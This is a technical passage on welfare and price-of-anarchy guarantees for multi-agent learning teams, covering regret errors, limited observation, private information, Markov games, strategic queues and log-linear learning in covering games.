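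Errors can also be multiplicative. If no agent could earn more than 1 + δ times its current reward by switching, the guarantee for valid utility games with k compromised agents is 1/(1 + (1 + δ)(1 + k)). With k = 3 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.185, compared with 0.2 for exact best responses.

Compromised agents should be easy to train. A blind agent's reward depends only on its own action, so its learning problem does not change while its teammates learn. Its regret can fall to nearly zero, but the factor 2 + k remains because even the agent's best choice may duplicate a teammate's work.

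### Errors in the network program

The linear program for arbitrary information networks also gives a bound for imperfect play. Its dual has a multiplier λ_j for each class of agents and a constraint for each way in which the classes can use a resource:

w(B) + Σ_j λ_j · [a_j · f_j(A_j) − b_j · f_j(A_j + 1)] ≤ μ · w(A).

As before, a_j is the number of members of class j that use the resource only in the current joint action, and b_j is the number that use it only in the optimal one.

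Take any joint action a and any optimal joint action o. Each resource then satisfies one of these constraints. The program lists only some of the possible arrangements, but Singh and Brown show that these constraints imply all the others. Now multiply each resource's constraint by the resource's value and add up the results:

- The terms w(B) add up to W*, and the terms w(A) add up to W(a).
- The terms a_j · f_j(A_j) are what members of class j now earn on resources they would leave.
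- The terms b_j · f_j(A_j + 1) are what they would earn on resources they would join, if each switched alone.
- Members that use a resource in both cases earn the same on it before and after their own switch, so they cancel out.

The result is

W* + Σ_j λ_j · Σ_{i in class j} [U_i(a) − U_i(o_i, a_{-i})] ≤ μ · W(a).

Singh and Brown add up the resources in the same way, with an equilibrium in place of a, but no step above requires one. Since no λ_j is negative, replacing each agent's possible gain with an upper bound e_i gives

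W(a) ≥ (W* − Σ_j λ_j · Σ_{i in class j} e_i)/μ.

Averaging over rounds turns e_i into average regret, just as Chandan and colleagues average generalized smoothness over a coarse correlated equilibrium under full observation. With no regret, the guarantee is 1/μ, which is the exact price of anarchy for pure equilibria. Coarse correlated equilibria include the pure ones, so their guarantee cannot be higher, and both classes have the same price of anarchy in every information network.

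Singh and Brown state their theorems only for pure equilibria, apart from a remark on mixed equilibria when agents reinforce each other. No one seems to have published an extension of the network program to learning agents.

The extension matters most for games without a pure equilibrium. In the earlier circle of three agents, with a shared area worth 1 and private areas worth 0.5, the optimum is 2 and μ is 2 under marginal contribution, so agents without regret must average a welfare of at least 1. If each agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the shared area and its private one, both options earn it 0.5 on average, so no agent can gain by changing its behaviour. The team then covers the shared area with probability 7/8 and earns 0.75 on average from private areas, for an average welfare of 1.625.

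### The price of an error

The multiplier λ_j measures how much an error in class j counts. For covering problems with marginal-contribution rewards, Singh and Brown prove that every λ_j is 1. A ten-agent team with W* = 100 and a regret of 2 per agent therefore has a guarantee of 40 with full observation. It keeps that guarantee even if half its links are missing, as long as every pair of agents still has at least one of its two links.

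Errors lower the welfare guarantee more when agents reinforce each other. With w(j) = j² and ten agents that each ignore the others, both μ and every λ_j are 10, so each unit of error lowers the guarantee by one unit. If W* = 100, the guarantee for exact play is 10. An error of 0.5 per agent cuts it to 5, although the errors add up to 5 percent of the optimum. Welfare falls to 5 when a common resource is worth 1 to a single user and every agent instead takes a private one worth 0.5.

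Prices can differ within a team. Suppose two vehicles search areas that are worth 1 times their value when one vehicle searches them and 1.5 times when both do. Vehicle 1 is blind, vehicle 2 observes it, and rewards are marginal contributions. An area that nobody searches now but vehicle 1 would search in the optimum requires λ_1 ≥ 1. Three other constraints then fix the solution:

- 1 + λ_1 ≤ 1.5μ, for an area that both search now and only vehicle 2 would search in the optimum. This gives μ ≥ 4/3.
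- 1 + λ_1 − 0.5λ_2 ≤ μ, for an area that vehicle 1 searches now and vehicle 2 would take over.
- λ_2 ≤ μ, for an area that only vehicle 2 searches now and nobody would search in the optimum.

The lowest possible μ is 4/3, with λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 4/3. The bound is

W(a) ≥ 0.75 · W* − 0.75 · e_1 − e_2.

If W* is 12, an error of 1 by the blind vehicle lowers the guarantee from 9 to 8.25, while the same error by vehicle 2 lowers it to 8. An engineer with little training time should therefore probably spend more of it on vehicle 2. Such comparisons only make sense if both rewards use the same units, because doubling a class's rewards doubles its errors and halves its λ_j.

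The best multipliers for exact play may not be the best when errors are large. In this example, λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 and μ = 3/2 also satisfy every constraint. With e_1 = 0 and e_2 = 4, they give a bound of (12 − 4)/1.5 ≈ 5.33, while the original multipliers give 5. Given estimates of W* and the errors, an engineer can search all valid multipliers for the highest bound.

The inequality also covers agents that would lose by switching to their part of the optimum, whose negative e_i raises the guarantee. In a valid utility game with W* = 100 and three compromised agents, if each of ten agents would lose 1 by switching, welfare is at least 110/5 = 22 instead of 20. For congestion games with incentives, *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) computes bounds that depend on a similar quantity, the stability margin, which measures the agents' total satisfaction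 with their equilibrium choices.

The worst games are often unstable in this sense. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) proves that arbitrarily small changes to a worst-case game with compromised agents can make its equilibria optimal. This offers little protection to a trained team, because agents with learning errors may not respond to such small changes. If a blind agent is in a crowded area worth 1 and a free area is worth 1.001, an agent that best-responds exactly will move to the free area, but one with an error of 0.001 may stay.

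### Missing policy input and missing reward input

The network penalty applies when the reward omits teammates. If the reward counts every agent and only the policy's inputs are limited, agents that learn from repeated play can keep the full-observation guarantee.

The earlier game shows the difference. Agent 2 can use only A, while agent 1 can use A or C. If agent 1's reward leaves out agent 2, agent 1 can stay on A forever with no regret. If its reward is instead its marginal contribution to the whole team, it earns 0 on A and 1 on C. Trying both then gives it reason to choose C, even if its policy receives only its own past rewards and never observes agent 2.

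Since an agent can keep its regret low using only its own payoffs, the full-observation bound still holds for average play. In large covering problems, a team can include five agents whose policies observe no other agents and still have a guarantee of 0.63 under Gairing's rule. If the rewards of those five agents also ignore all other agents, no rule can guarantee more than 1/6, or about 0.17, however long they train.

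The missing policy input instead slows learning. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took has to try the others to learn what they earn. With 20 actions, it needs roughly 20 times as many rounds under standard regret bounds as an agent that sees what every action would have earned.

The agent must also have a way to receive the full reward. A robot that enters an area and finds it already searched can measure its low contribution directly. In other systems, a base station might calculate each agent's reward and send it as a single number, which takes much less bandwidth than sending every teammate's action. But if a jammer blocks that message too, and the robot instead computes its reward from what it can observe, the network penalty returns.

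Collins and colleagues offer another way to save bandwidth. Their algorithm computes a minimal communication network that has the same performance guarantee as full information. That guarantee applies to equilibria, so a bound for a team of learners would still need the error terms.

### Repeated play and deployment

These regret bounds assume that the agents repeat one game. If the game changes between rounds, low regret can guarantee little, because even the best fixed action may earn little. Suppose a single robot chooses between two areas, and the valuable one alternates from round to round. Either fixed choice earns half of what is possible, so a robot that earns half has no regret. With 20 areas that take turns, it could earn a twentieth of the optimum and still have no regret. The robot has no teammates, so the loss doesn't come from equilibrium or observation.

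The agents also need enough rounds for their regret to become small compared with W*, and the early, badly played rounds count towards the average. A team that trains in a simulator can get these rounds easily, but its guarantee applies only to the simulated game.

Engineers often freeze the policies after training, and a frozen team cannot respond if a teammate breaks down. Suppose one vehicle covers an area worth 10 and another covers an area worth 1. If the first vehicle fails, the second can discover that the first area now gives a higher reward if it is still learning. If its policy is frozen, it may stay where it is, and welfare is then 1 when it could be 10.

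Even if nothing changes, the last joint action may be much worse than the guaranteed average. The agents can instead replay one randomly chosen round, but this requires a shared random number. When welfare has diminishing returns, each agent can independently draw one of its own past actions, and the team keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of its average welfare in training. This follows from two known properties of such functions, which *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) uses for a different purpose.

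The ten vehicles that spread out in half the rounds and crowded together in the other half covered 5.5 areas on average. Because each vehicle visited every area equally often, independent draws would cover 10 · (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5 areas on average, more than in training. Independent draws can also reduce coverage. Two vehicles that always swap areas cover both in every round, but would cover only 1.5 on average if they drew separately. For neural networks, an engineer could save each agent's policy after every round and let each agent pick one of its saved versions at random. With three compromised agents and errors of 2 each, the guarantee of 16 would become about 10.

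### Private information

An agent may also not know its teammates' circumstances. In game theory, an agent's type is the information only that agent has, such as its remaining fuel or the areas it can reach. A policy then chooses an action for each type. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy gives it the highest average reward given its own type, with the other policies held fixed. The benchmark W* is demanding because it is now the average welfare achieved by a planner who knows every type and picks the best joint action each time.

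The ordinary smoothness proof breaks down at the switch to o_i. Agent i's part of the optimum depends on everyone's types, and it knows only its own. Syrgkanis (2012), in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*, gets around this with a hypothetical switch:

- Agent i draws imaginary types for its teammates from the known distribution. It then plays its part of the optimum for these types and its own real one.
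- This is a policy the agent could have used, so at an equilibrium it would not gain on average.
- If types are independent, the teammates' real and imaginary types have the same distribution and can trade places in the calculation. The average reward is then the same as if o_i belonged to the optimum for the real types while the teammates acted on imaginary ones.
- Every agent's switch now belongs to the same optimum and is made against the same joint action, so the smoothness inequality applies.

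The bound λ/(1 + μ) therefore carries over unchanged. The proof assumes that types are independent and that a teammate's type affects an agent's reward only through the teammate's action. Because the proof mixes actions chosen for one set of types with rewards for another, Syrgkanis uses the equilibrium condition a second time, noting that an agent does not gain by acting as if it had a different type.

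Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, proves a similar extension theorem for independent types. Fujii explicitly proves a guarantee of at least half the optimal welfare for valid utility games.

To include learning errors, let e_i be how much more agent i could have earned on average with the best policy based on its own type. The bound for valid utility games is then (W* − Σ_i e_i)/2. Matching the best policy is harder than matching the best single action. With ten actions and 20 types there are 10^20 policies, but regret bounds depend on the logarithm of that number, which is only 20 times as large as for ten actions. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos) also extends near-optimal welfare under no-regret learning from public to private information.

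Private information does not lower the worst-case guarantee when types are independent, because the argument for compromised agents allows the same exchange of real and imaginary types. In a valid utility game with k blind or isolated agents and errors e_i, average welfare is still at least (W* − Σ_i e_i)/(2 + k). For the team with W* = 100, three compromised agents and an error of 2 for every agent, this bound is 16.

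A coordinator that knows the agents' types can make welfare worse. In one of Fujii's examples, half the agents are immobile, and each can reach only one randomly chosen area. The other half are mobile. They can go anywhere, and they take the whole reward for any area they share with an immobile agent. The coordinator sends each mobile agent to an area that an immobile one already covers. The mobile agent has no better information and expects to earn as much there as elsewhere, so it follows the advice. In large teams, welfare is only about 44 percent of the optimum. If the coordinator instead has to rely on types that the agents report, and no agent can gain by misreporting or disobeying, welfare is again guaranteed to be at least half the optimum.

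### Correlated types

When types are correlated, the guarantee for valid utility games can fall to the order of 1/√n for n agents. In a simple version of Fujii's example, there are 100 agents, and each agent's type is a list of ten numbers between 1 and 100. In each round, one of the ten positions is chosen at random. The agents' numbers are all different in that position, and their lists are identical in the other nine. Each agent picks a position and covers the item identified by that position and the agent's number there.

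If all agents pick the selected position, they cover 100 items. But an agent can't tell from its own list which position that is, so it has a one in ten chance of picking it. On average, ten agents pick it and cover ten items. Agents who pick the same one of the other nine positions all cover the same item, so those positions add at most nine items in total. The team therefore covers at most 19 of the 100 items on average.

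Better rewards or longer training would not help, since the limit holds for any policies that use only each agent's own list, even ones written by a central planner. Communication would help a great deal, because an agent that compared its list with one teammate's would see where they differ and know the selected position.

Fujii also proves that equilibria achieve at least half of what the best such policies could, even with correlated types. Learning errors can be subtracted from this bound in the same way. A team with low regret may therefore be close to the best its information allows but far from what a planner who knows everything could achieve.

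Some guarantees still hold when agents' types are correlated. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) reports that a bound for first-price auctions of a single item holds for correlated bidders because the switch in its proof depends only on the bidder's own type. The rule that ignores all teammates, which is optimal when agents reinforce each other, has the same advantage because each agent needs to know only its own options. The guarantee n/w(n) holds separately for every combination of types, so it holds however the types are related.

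## Proofs for policies that act over time

The guarantees so far assume that the agents face the same game in every round. But a robot that crosses a building or drains its battery changes the options it will have later, and perhaps those of its teammates. A Markov game models this by giving each round a state, such as every agent's position and battery level. The agents' joint action in that state affects both their rewards and the next state. An agent's value is its expected total reward. If the task has no fixed end, a reward t rounds ahead is usually multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

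In the one-shot proof, agent i switches to o_i while everyone else's actions stay the same. In a Markov game, the switch can change later states, and teammates whose policies depend on the state may then act differently.

### Low regret with poor results

Suppose a vehicle earns 1 per round for searching its current area. It could spend one round flying, earning nothing, to reach an area where searching earns 3 per round. If it never leaves, it has no regret as defined so far, because flying would have earned 0 in every round it played. This kind of regret takes the states as given, so it leaves out the higher rewards that flying would have led to.

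A team can do badly even if every agent looks far ahead. Suppose two robots each earn 1 per round by searching a corridor. If both push a heavy door in the same round, they earn nothing that round, but the door opens and each then earns 10 per round in the room behind it. If only one pushes, the door stays shut. When both robots always search the corridor, neither can gain by changing only its own policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the team's total value is then 20, whereas pushing the door together in the first round would give 180.

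A robot's immediate reward doesn't depend on what the other robot does, so the one-shot game in each state is (1, 0)-smooth and has a price of anarchy of 1. But raising the rewards behind the door can make the long-run ratio arbitrarily low, so a bound for the one-shot games cannot by itself bound the Markov game.

### Smoothness for long-run values

Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, deal with this by stating smoothness in terms of values instead of immediate rewards. Let V_i(π) be agent i's value under the joint policy π, and let W(π) be the sum of all agents' values. A Markov game is (α, β)-smooth if, from every starting state and for all joint policies π and π*,

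Σ_i V_i(π*_i, π_{-i}) ≥ α · W(π*) − β · W(π).

Each term on the left already includes every later effect of agent i's switch, including how its teammates' policies respond to the new states. The rest of the proof is the same as before. Let π* be an optimal joint policy with value W*, and suppose each agent's value is at least 1 − ε times what its best policy would give it against the others' current policies. Then

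W(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ_i V_i(π*_i, π_{-i}) ≥ (1 − ε) · (αW* − βW(π)),

and collecting the terms in W(π) gives

W(π) ≥ (1 − ε)α/(1 + (1 − ε)β) · W*.

This bound has the same form as the one-shot bound for multiplicative errors. If the agents' possible gains instead add up to at most E in reward units, the same steps give a bound of (αW* − E)/(1 + β).

The paper's definition of an approximate equilibrium puts the factor 1 − ε on the wrong side of the inequality. As printed, it requires an agent's best policy to be worth less than its current one, which is impossible when values are positive. The proof uses the version above, so the error does not affect the theorem.

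The smoothness condition is hard to check. An agent with 20 states and two actions has 2^20, or about a million, deterministic policies, and the inequality must hold for every pair of joint policies. Chen and colleagues give a sufficient condition that treats rewards and state changes separately, but it is restrictive. Its state-change part gives no guarantee for the robots at the door, because neither can reach the room if it alone switches policy. Its reward part requires the agents' rewards after switching to add up to at most a fixed multiple of the current welfare. Many covering games fail this requirement, since all vehicles may currently be in worthless areas while one of them could reach a valuable area.

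Some guarantees hold before the agents reach an equilibrium. In a Markov potential game, when an agent changes its policy, a function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own value. Suppose that the agent with the most to gain always moves next and plays a best response. If welfare is below α/((1 + β)(1 + σ)) of the optimum, for a chosen σ > 0, smoothness implies that the n agents' possible gains add up to more than σ(1 + β) times the current welfare. The largest gain is at least 1/n of this total. If the potential is positive and never exceeds the welfare, the move therefore multiplies the potential by at least 1 + σ(1 + β)/n. For five agents with α = β = 1 and σ = 0.1, this factor is 1.04. If the potential can grow at most tenfold, at most 58 moves can start from a policy with less than 45 percent of the optimal welfare.

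### Policy-gradient agents in coordination games

Chen and colleagues also trained teams of two, three and five agents. Each agent is in position 0 or 1 and chooses a position for the next round, which it reaches with probability 0.9. All agents receive the same reward, which encourages them to gather in one position. Every agent observes all the positions, and the training algorithms use exact gradients instead of estimates from sampled play.

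The simplest algorithm, policy gradient, adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Natural policy gradient rescales these steps to account for how the parameters affect the action probabilities. A third algorithm lets one agent at a time move towards a best response. When the policies were tables with separate parameters for each state, natural policy gradient converged fastest and reached the highest share of the optimal welfare, followed by the best-response algorithm and then policy gradient.

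Plain policy gradient learned faster and reached higher welfare with neural networks than with tables. Early in training, the network version also outperformed natural policy gradient with tables, but natural policy gradient with tables finished ahead of every network. With five agents, its lead over the best network was still large. Penalizing action probabilities close to zero raised the networks' welfare and reduced what agents could still gain by switching policies, especially in the largest team.

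The training method therefore affected how good the outcome was, which a worst-case bound cannot predict. The experiment compares algorithms and does not test how tight the bound is. Its conditions were also favourable, with full observation, a common reward and no sampling noise. Larger teams would be harder, because the number of joint states doubles with each added agent, from 4 for two agents to 32 for five and over a million for 20. The proven number of steps for policy gradient with the penalty grows with the square of the number of joint states.

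### Agents that do not affect each other's states

Checking smoothness is much easier if no agent can change another's state. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks of H rounds in which each agent has a local state, such as its position. An agent's next local state depends only on its current one and its own action. Rewards may depend on all agents' states and actions, but each agent observes only its own local state.

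In this setting it is enough to check one round at a time. Write r_i(s, a) for agent i's reward in a round and W(s, a) for the welfare in that round. The condition is that, for all states and actions,

Σ_i r_i(s, a) − Σ_i r_i(s*_i, s_{-i}, a*_i, a_{-i}) ≤ (1 + μ) · W(s, a) − λ · W(s*, a*).

This is generalized smoothness, except that an agent now switches both its local state and its action. The proof of the bound uses two separate hypothetical runs of the task. In run A, all agents follow an equilibrium π, and in run B, they all follow an optimal joint policy π*.

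- At the equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to π*_i.
- If agent i does switch alone, its own states and actions have the same distribution as in run B, because no teammate influences them.
- The teammates' states and actions have the same distribution as in run A, because agent i does not influence them.
- Agent i's expected reward after switching is therefore the average of r_i with its own part taken from run B and everything else from run A.
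- Applying the smoothness condition in every round and adding up gives 0 ≤ (1 + μ) · W(π) − λ · W(π*).

The guarantee is again λ/(1 + μ), and it relies on both limited observation and separate state changes. If teammates could see agent i and react to it, their actions would no longer match run A, even if agent i could not change their states. Limited observation therefore helps this proof, as long as the rewards still account for every agent.

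The theorem compares the equilibrium with the best joint policy based on local states, but the same proof also covers comparison with a planner who observes everything. Agent i cannot follow that planner's policy, because it depends on the teammates' states. But in each round and local state, agent i can choose each action with the same probability as the planner would on average. Its local states and actions then have the same probabilities in every round as under the planner, so the rest of the proof still holds.

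Zhang and colleagues also cover approximate equilibria. If the gains agents could make by changing their own policies unilaterally sum to E, welfare is at least (λW* − E)/(1 + μ). They leave coarse correlated equilibria for future work, but the extension is short for a team that repeats the same H-round task, because the smoothness condition holds for every joint policy. Average welfare is then at least (λW* − Σ_i e_i)/(1 + μ), where e_i is agent i's average regret compared with its best fixed policy for the whole task. By this measure, the vehicle that never flies to the better area does have regret.

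A price-of-anarchy bound that holds in every round may fail over all rounds together, even if agents' states do not influence each other. In a counterexample from the paper, two agents each choose X or Y and stay there for two rounds. In round one, each earns 2 if they are together and 0 if they are apart. In round two, each earns 1 for every agent on Y. Taken alone, round one has a price of anarchy of 1/2, because both agents may toss a fair coin and earn 1 on average instead of 2. Round two has a price of anarchy of 1, since Y is always better. Over both rounds, in one equilibrium each agent picks X with probability 3/4 and earns 1.75 on average, although each could earn 4. The ratio is 7/16, or about 0.44, which is lower than in either round alone. Smoothness rules this out by requiring the same λ and μ in every round.

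### Robots in a dynamic covering game

Zhang and colleagues tested their approach with three robots on a 7-by-7 grid, where nine cells in three of the corners were worth 1 each. The robots moved for ten rounds and covered the cells around them, but one move in three was replaced by a random one. They learned with total welfare, marginal contribution or Gairing's rule as the reward. All three rewards keep their one-shot guarantees of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.632, respectively.

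Under all three rewards, the gains from switching fell almost to zero and welfare reached about 50 of a possible 70, or 0.71 of the optimum. Gairing's rule therefore had no clear advantage here, despite its higher guarantee.

The paper also proves how much data the algorithm needs to find an approximate equilibrium, but the result has no practical use for the grid. The required number of runs grows with 1/c^6, where c is a lower bound on the probability of being in any given state in any given round. For this game the paper uses c = (1/49) · (1/6)^10, or about 3 in 10 billion, so the formula gives more than 10^60 runs, while the experiment used about 82,000.

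When agents can affect each other's states, an agent can raise its marginal contribution in each round while lowering welfare. Suppose area A is worth 10 per round and area B is worth 6. If robot 2 covers A and robot 1 covers B, welfare is 16 and robot 1's marginal contribution is 6. But if robot 1 can shut a gate that keeps robot 2 away from both areas, it can take A. Its marginal contribution then rises to 10 per round, although welfare falls to 10. A designer can prevent this by subtracting the welfare that the team would have achieved over the whole task without robot 1, but this requires simulating the task without that robot.

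### Queues that remember past failures

*Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) studies low-regret routers that learn which servers to use. In each round, every router with packets waiting sends its oldest one to a server. A server attempts only the oldest packet it receives and succeeds with a fixed probability. Unserved packets go back to their routers, so the queues carry over to the next round.

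A single round is a covering game in which each server is a resource worth its success probability. If every round started afresh, low regret would guarantee at least half the possible throughput, which suggests that doubling the servers' capacity would make up for the lack of coordination. But unserved packets add to later traffic, so the objective is stability, meaning that the expected backlog stays bounded forever.

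In one example, two routers each receive a packet in 51 percent of rounds. One server always succeeds and the other succeeds 49 percent of the time. If both routers always use the fast server, each gets a packet through in about half of the rounds. Either router would have done slightly worse using the slow server, so neither has regret. But 1.02 packets arrive per round on average and only one leaves, so the backlog grows by about 200 packets every 10,000 rounds.

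It would be enough for one router to send one packet in 20 to the slow server. While both routers have a backlog, the two servers would then process 1 + 0.05 × 0.49, or about 1.025, packets per round. The router that makes this change would also benefit, because the other router would clear its backlog faster and so have newer packets, giving the first router's older packets priority at the fast server. But the first router would now have regret, because regret is calculated with the actual sequence of states held fixed, and in those states the fast server would have served it more often.

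Gaitonde and Tardos prove that routers with low regret keep the system stable if a central scheduler could handle twice the arrival rates. No smaller factor is enough in general. Suppose ten routers each receive 0.11 packets per round, one server always succeeds, and nine others succeed with probability 0.09. If all ten routers use the best server, each gets a packet through in 0.1 of the rounds. Switching to another server would lower that to 0.09, so none has regret. But the backlog grows by 0.1 packets per round, even though 1.1 packets arrive and the servers' total capacity is 1.81. In larger versions, the capacity approaches twice the arrivals.

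Doubling the capacity is enough for stability only because servers give priority to older packets. If servers instead choose at random among the packets they receive, a system of n routers can be unstable even with a capacity margin on the order of n^(1/3). Routers with little traffic can crowd the best servers, and routers with heavy traffic then keep falling further behind.

Routers need less spare capacity if they are patient, meaning that each one minimizes the long-run growth of its own backlog. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) shows that when such routers choose fixed probabilities for the servers, every equilibrium is stable if the system has e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the capacity that central scheduling needs. This factor cannot be lowered, because when many identical routers choose at random among equally many identical servers,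 only about 63 percent of the servers receive a packet. The proof gradually changes the equilibrium into a simpler joint strategy, instead of switching one agent at a time as a smoothness proof does. It assumes that the routers are at an equilibrium and does not show that learning routers would reach one.

Small design changes can matter as much as patience. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, let each server hold one packet until it succeeds. Routers with low regret then keep the system stable without any priority rule if total capacity is more than three times total arrivals and each router receives a packet in less than half of the rounds. The proof looks at long periods and distinguishes two cases:

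- If every server holds a packet at least half the time, the servers process about half their total capacity, which is more than 1.5 times the arrivals.
- If some server is free more than half the time, a router with a backlog could have placed a packet there in about half of the rounds. With low regret it must have done nearly as well, so it sends packets faster than it receives them.

Abel and colleagues also show that a factor of at least 2 is necessary, but they do not know whether 3 can be lowered.

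### Policies that use nearby information

In a large system, an agent may mostly influence the agents near it. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, place the agents on a graph where each agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states. Their examples include traffic signals, epidemics and wireless users who share access points. The objective is the agents' average reward.

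Influence travels one link, or hop, per round. If someone changes the state of an agent more than k hops away, agent i's rewards stay the same for the first k rounds after the current one. If rewards lie between 0 and r, the change can therefore affect agent i's value by at most

r · (γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + …) = r · γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ).

This is the exponential decay property. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves that it holds at rate γ whenever each agent's policy depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. Qu and colleagues use the property to train each agent with value estimates that leave out agents more than k hops away.

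How useful this is depends on γ. To limit the effect of distant agents to 1 percent of the maximum value, k must be 6 for γ = 0.5 but 43 for γ = 0.9. On a square grid, a 6-hop neighbourhood has 85 agents and a 43-hop one has 3,785. Storing the estimates in a table takes a lot of memory even for small neighbourhoods. With two states and two actions per agent, the table has 1,024 entries for k = 1 and about 67 million for k = 2. In practice, the method depends on influence fading faster than discounting alone ensures, as it does in some systems. Without discounting, *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves exponential decay by assuming weak interactions and small neighbourhoods.

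Decay of influence does not by itself guarantee good welfare. Qu and colleagues' algorithm finds an approximate stationary point, which is a policy that small adjustments hardly improve. For the two robots at the door, always searching the corridor is such a policy, but it achieves only a ninth of the optimal welfare.

*Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) proves that some policy using only information from agents within k hops comes close to the best policy that observes the whole system, and that its algorithm finds a near-optimal one. The gap shrinks polynomially in k, which is slower than exponentially. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) obtains an exponentially small loss, but for policies whose dependence on distant agents already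 fades exponentially.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues prove a welfare guarantee that could be much stronger than 1/2. However, it applies to agents that share one objective and follow a particular algorithm, so it does not cover the equilibria of other local rewards. The objective also includes a bonus for random behaviour. With 100 agents, two actions each and a bonus weight of 0.01, the bonus can reach 0.69 per round, while the average reward might be at most 1. A designer would have to reduce the weight as the team grows to keep the guarantee meaningful for actual welfare.

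For agents with their own rewards, *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (2023) bounds how much each agent could still gain on average by switching policies. If such a game were also (α, β)-smooth, one could subtract the sum of these gains from the welfare guarantee, as before. No published result seems to establish smoothness for a broad class of networked games.

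### The missing general theorem

Smoothness works better when the game changes for reasons outside the agents' control, such as the weather. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a version of the smoothness condition that depends on the current context. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares agents with a benchmark whose action can change over time and obtains better welfare guarantees than ordinary regret does.

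The general question is open when the agents' actions change the state. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) asks for a way to combine smoothness conditions for individual states into a bound on the long-run welfare of independent learners. He counts this among the three most important open problems between game theory and reinforcement learning, and notes that it may be impossible. No newer theorem appears to settle the question.

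The example of the robots at the door rules out the simplest version of the theorem, since every state in it is perfectly smooth in its immediate rewards. A general theorem would also have to limit either how one agent's actions can change the states others face or how much a team can gain from state changes that no agent can cause alone.

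## Simple learning rules in exact analysis and simulation

A regret bound covers every learning rule that keeps regret low, so a designer cannot use it to predict what one particular rule will do. When a rule has simple equations, researchers can calculate or simulate how the agents end up behaving. The outcome is often far from the guarantee, sometimes above it and sometimes below.

### Noise among blind and isolated agents

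In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. This agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(U_i/τ), where U_i is its reward for that action and τ > 0 is the temperature. It almost always plays a best response when τ is near 0, and picks almost uniformly at random when τ is very large.

Grimsman and colleagues (2020) simulate this rule in a covering game with ten agents, nine of them compromised. All ten can use a central resource worth 1. Each compromised agent also has a private resource worth 0.95, and the normal agent has one worth 0.05. Each agent's reward is its marginal contribution to welfare. In the optimum, the normal agent takes the central resource and the others take their private ones, for a welfare of 1 + 9 × 0.95 = 9.55. But the compromised agents cannot observe anyone, so each of them prefers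 the central resource. If they are blind, the normal agent observes them there and takes its private resource, and welfare is 1.05. If they are isolated, the normal agent cannot observe them either, so it also takes the central resource, and welfare is 1.

The simulation ran for 200,000 steps at each temperature. The lowest average welfare was 1.050015 with blind agents and 1.000034 with isolated ones, both about a tenth of the optimum. Welfare rose with the temperature until it matched that of purely random play.

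With blind agents the averages also follow directly from the rule, because each blind agent's choice depends only on its own two rewards:

| Temperature | Chance that a blind agent is on its private resource | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.016 | 0.04 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.29 |

Noise helps because the equilibrium is among the worst joint actions in the game. If every agent uses one of its two resources, welfare cannot fall below 1, so noise can barely reduce it. A blind agent that picks its private resource by mistake loses 0.05 in reward but adds 0.95 to welfare.

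The worst-case bound, by contrast, falls when agents make errors. For this team, it is 9.55/10 = 0.955 with exact best responses and (9.55 − 9 × 0.05)/10 = 0.91 if each blind agent has an error of 0.05. The bound must also hold in games where mistakes reduce welfare, and this game is one of them when all ten agents observe one another. Every equilibrium then has a welfare of at least 8.65, much better than random play.

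### Choosing a temperature before communication fails

A designer may have to fix the temperature without knowing whether the agents will be able to communicate. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) studies this choice for covering games in which each agent picks one resource and earns its marginal contribution.

With full observation, log-linear learning favours the best equilibrium. Since an agent's move changes its marginal contribution and the welfare equally, the long-run probability of a joint action a is proportional to exp(W(a)/τ). In the covering game with two agents, the optimum has welfare 2 and the other three joint actions have welfare 1. At τ = 0.2, the agents spend 98 percent of their time at the optimum, although the price of anarchy is 1/2.

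However, the agents can take a very long time to reach their long-run behavior. Suppose that A is worth 1.1 and B is worth 1, and that agent 2 chooses between A and a private area worth 0.1 instead of staying idle. With agent 1 on A and agent 2 on its private area, welfare is 1.2 out of a possible 2.1, and either agent would lose 0.1 by moving. The agents need about 44,000 updates on average to escape this equilibrium at τ = 0.01, and nearly a billion at τ = 0.005.

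Hill and colleagues prove that in any given game, some temperature keeps welfare as close to the optimum as desired under full observation and above zero when all agents are blind. The second half of this theorem promises little, since any positive temperature gives the optimum some probability. Their numerical example is more informative. One agent always covers a central resource worth 1. Each of 99 others can join it there or choose among its own resources, of which one is worth 0.75, one 0.25 and 25 only 0.01 each. The paper highlights a temperature of 0.107, and its formulas also give the other rows:

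| Temperature | Share of the optimum, full observation | Share of the optimum, all agents blind |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.107 | 97% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 22% |
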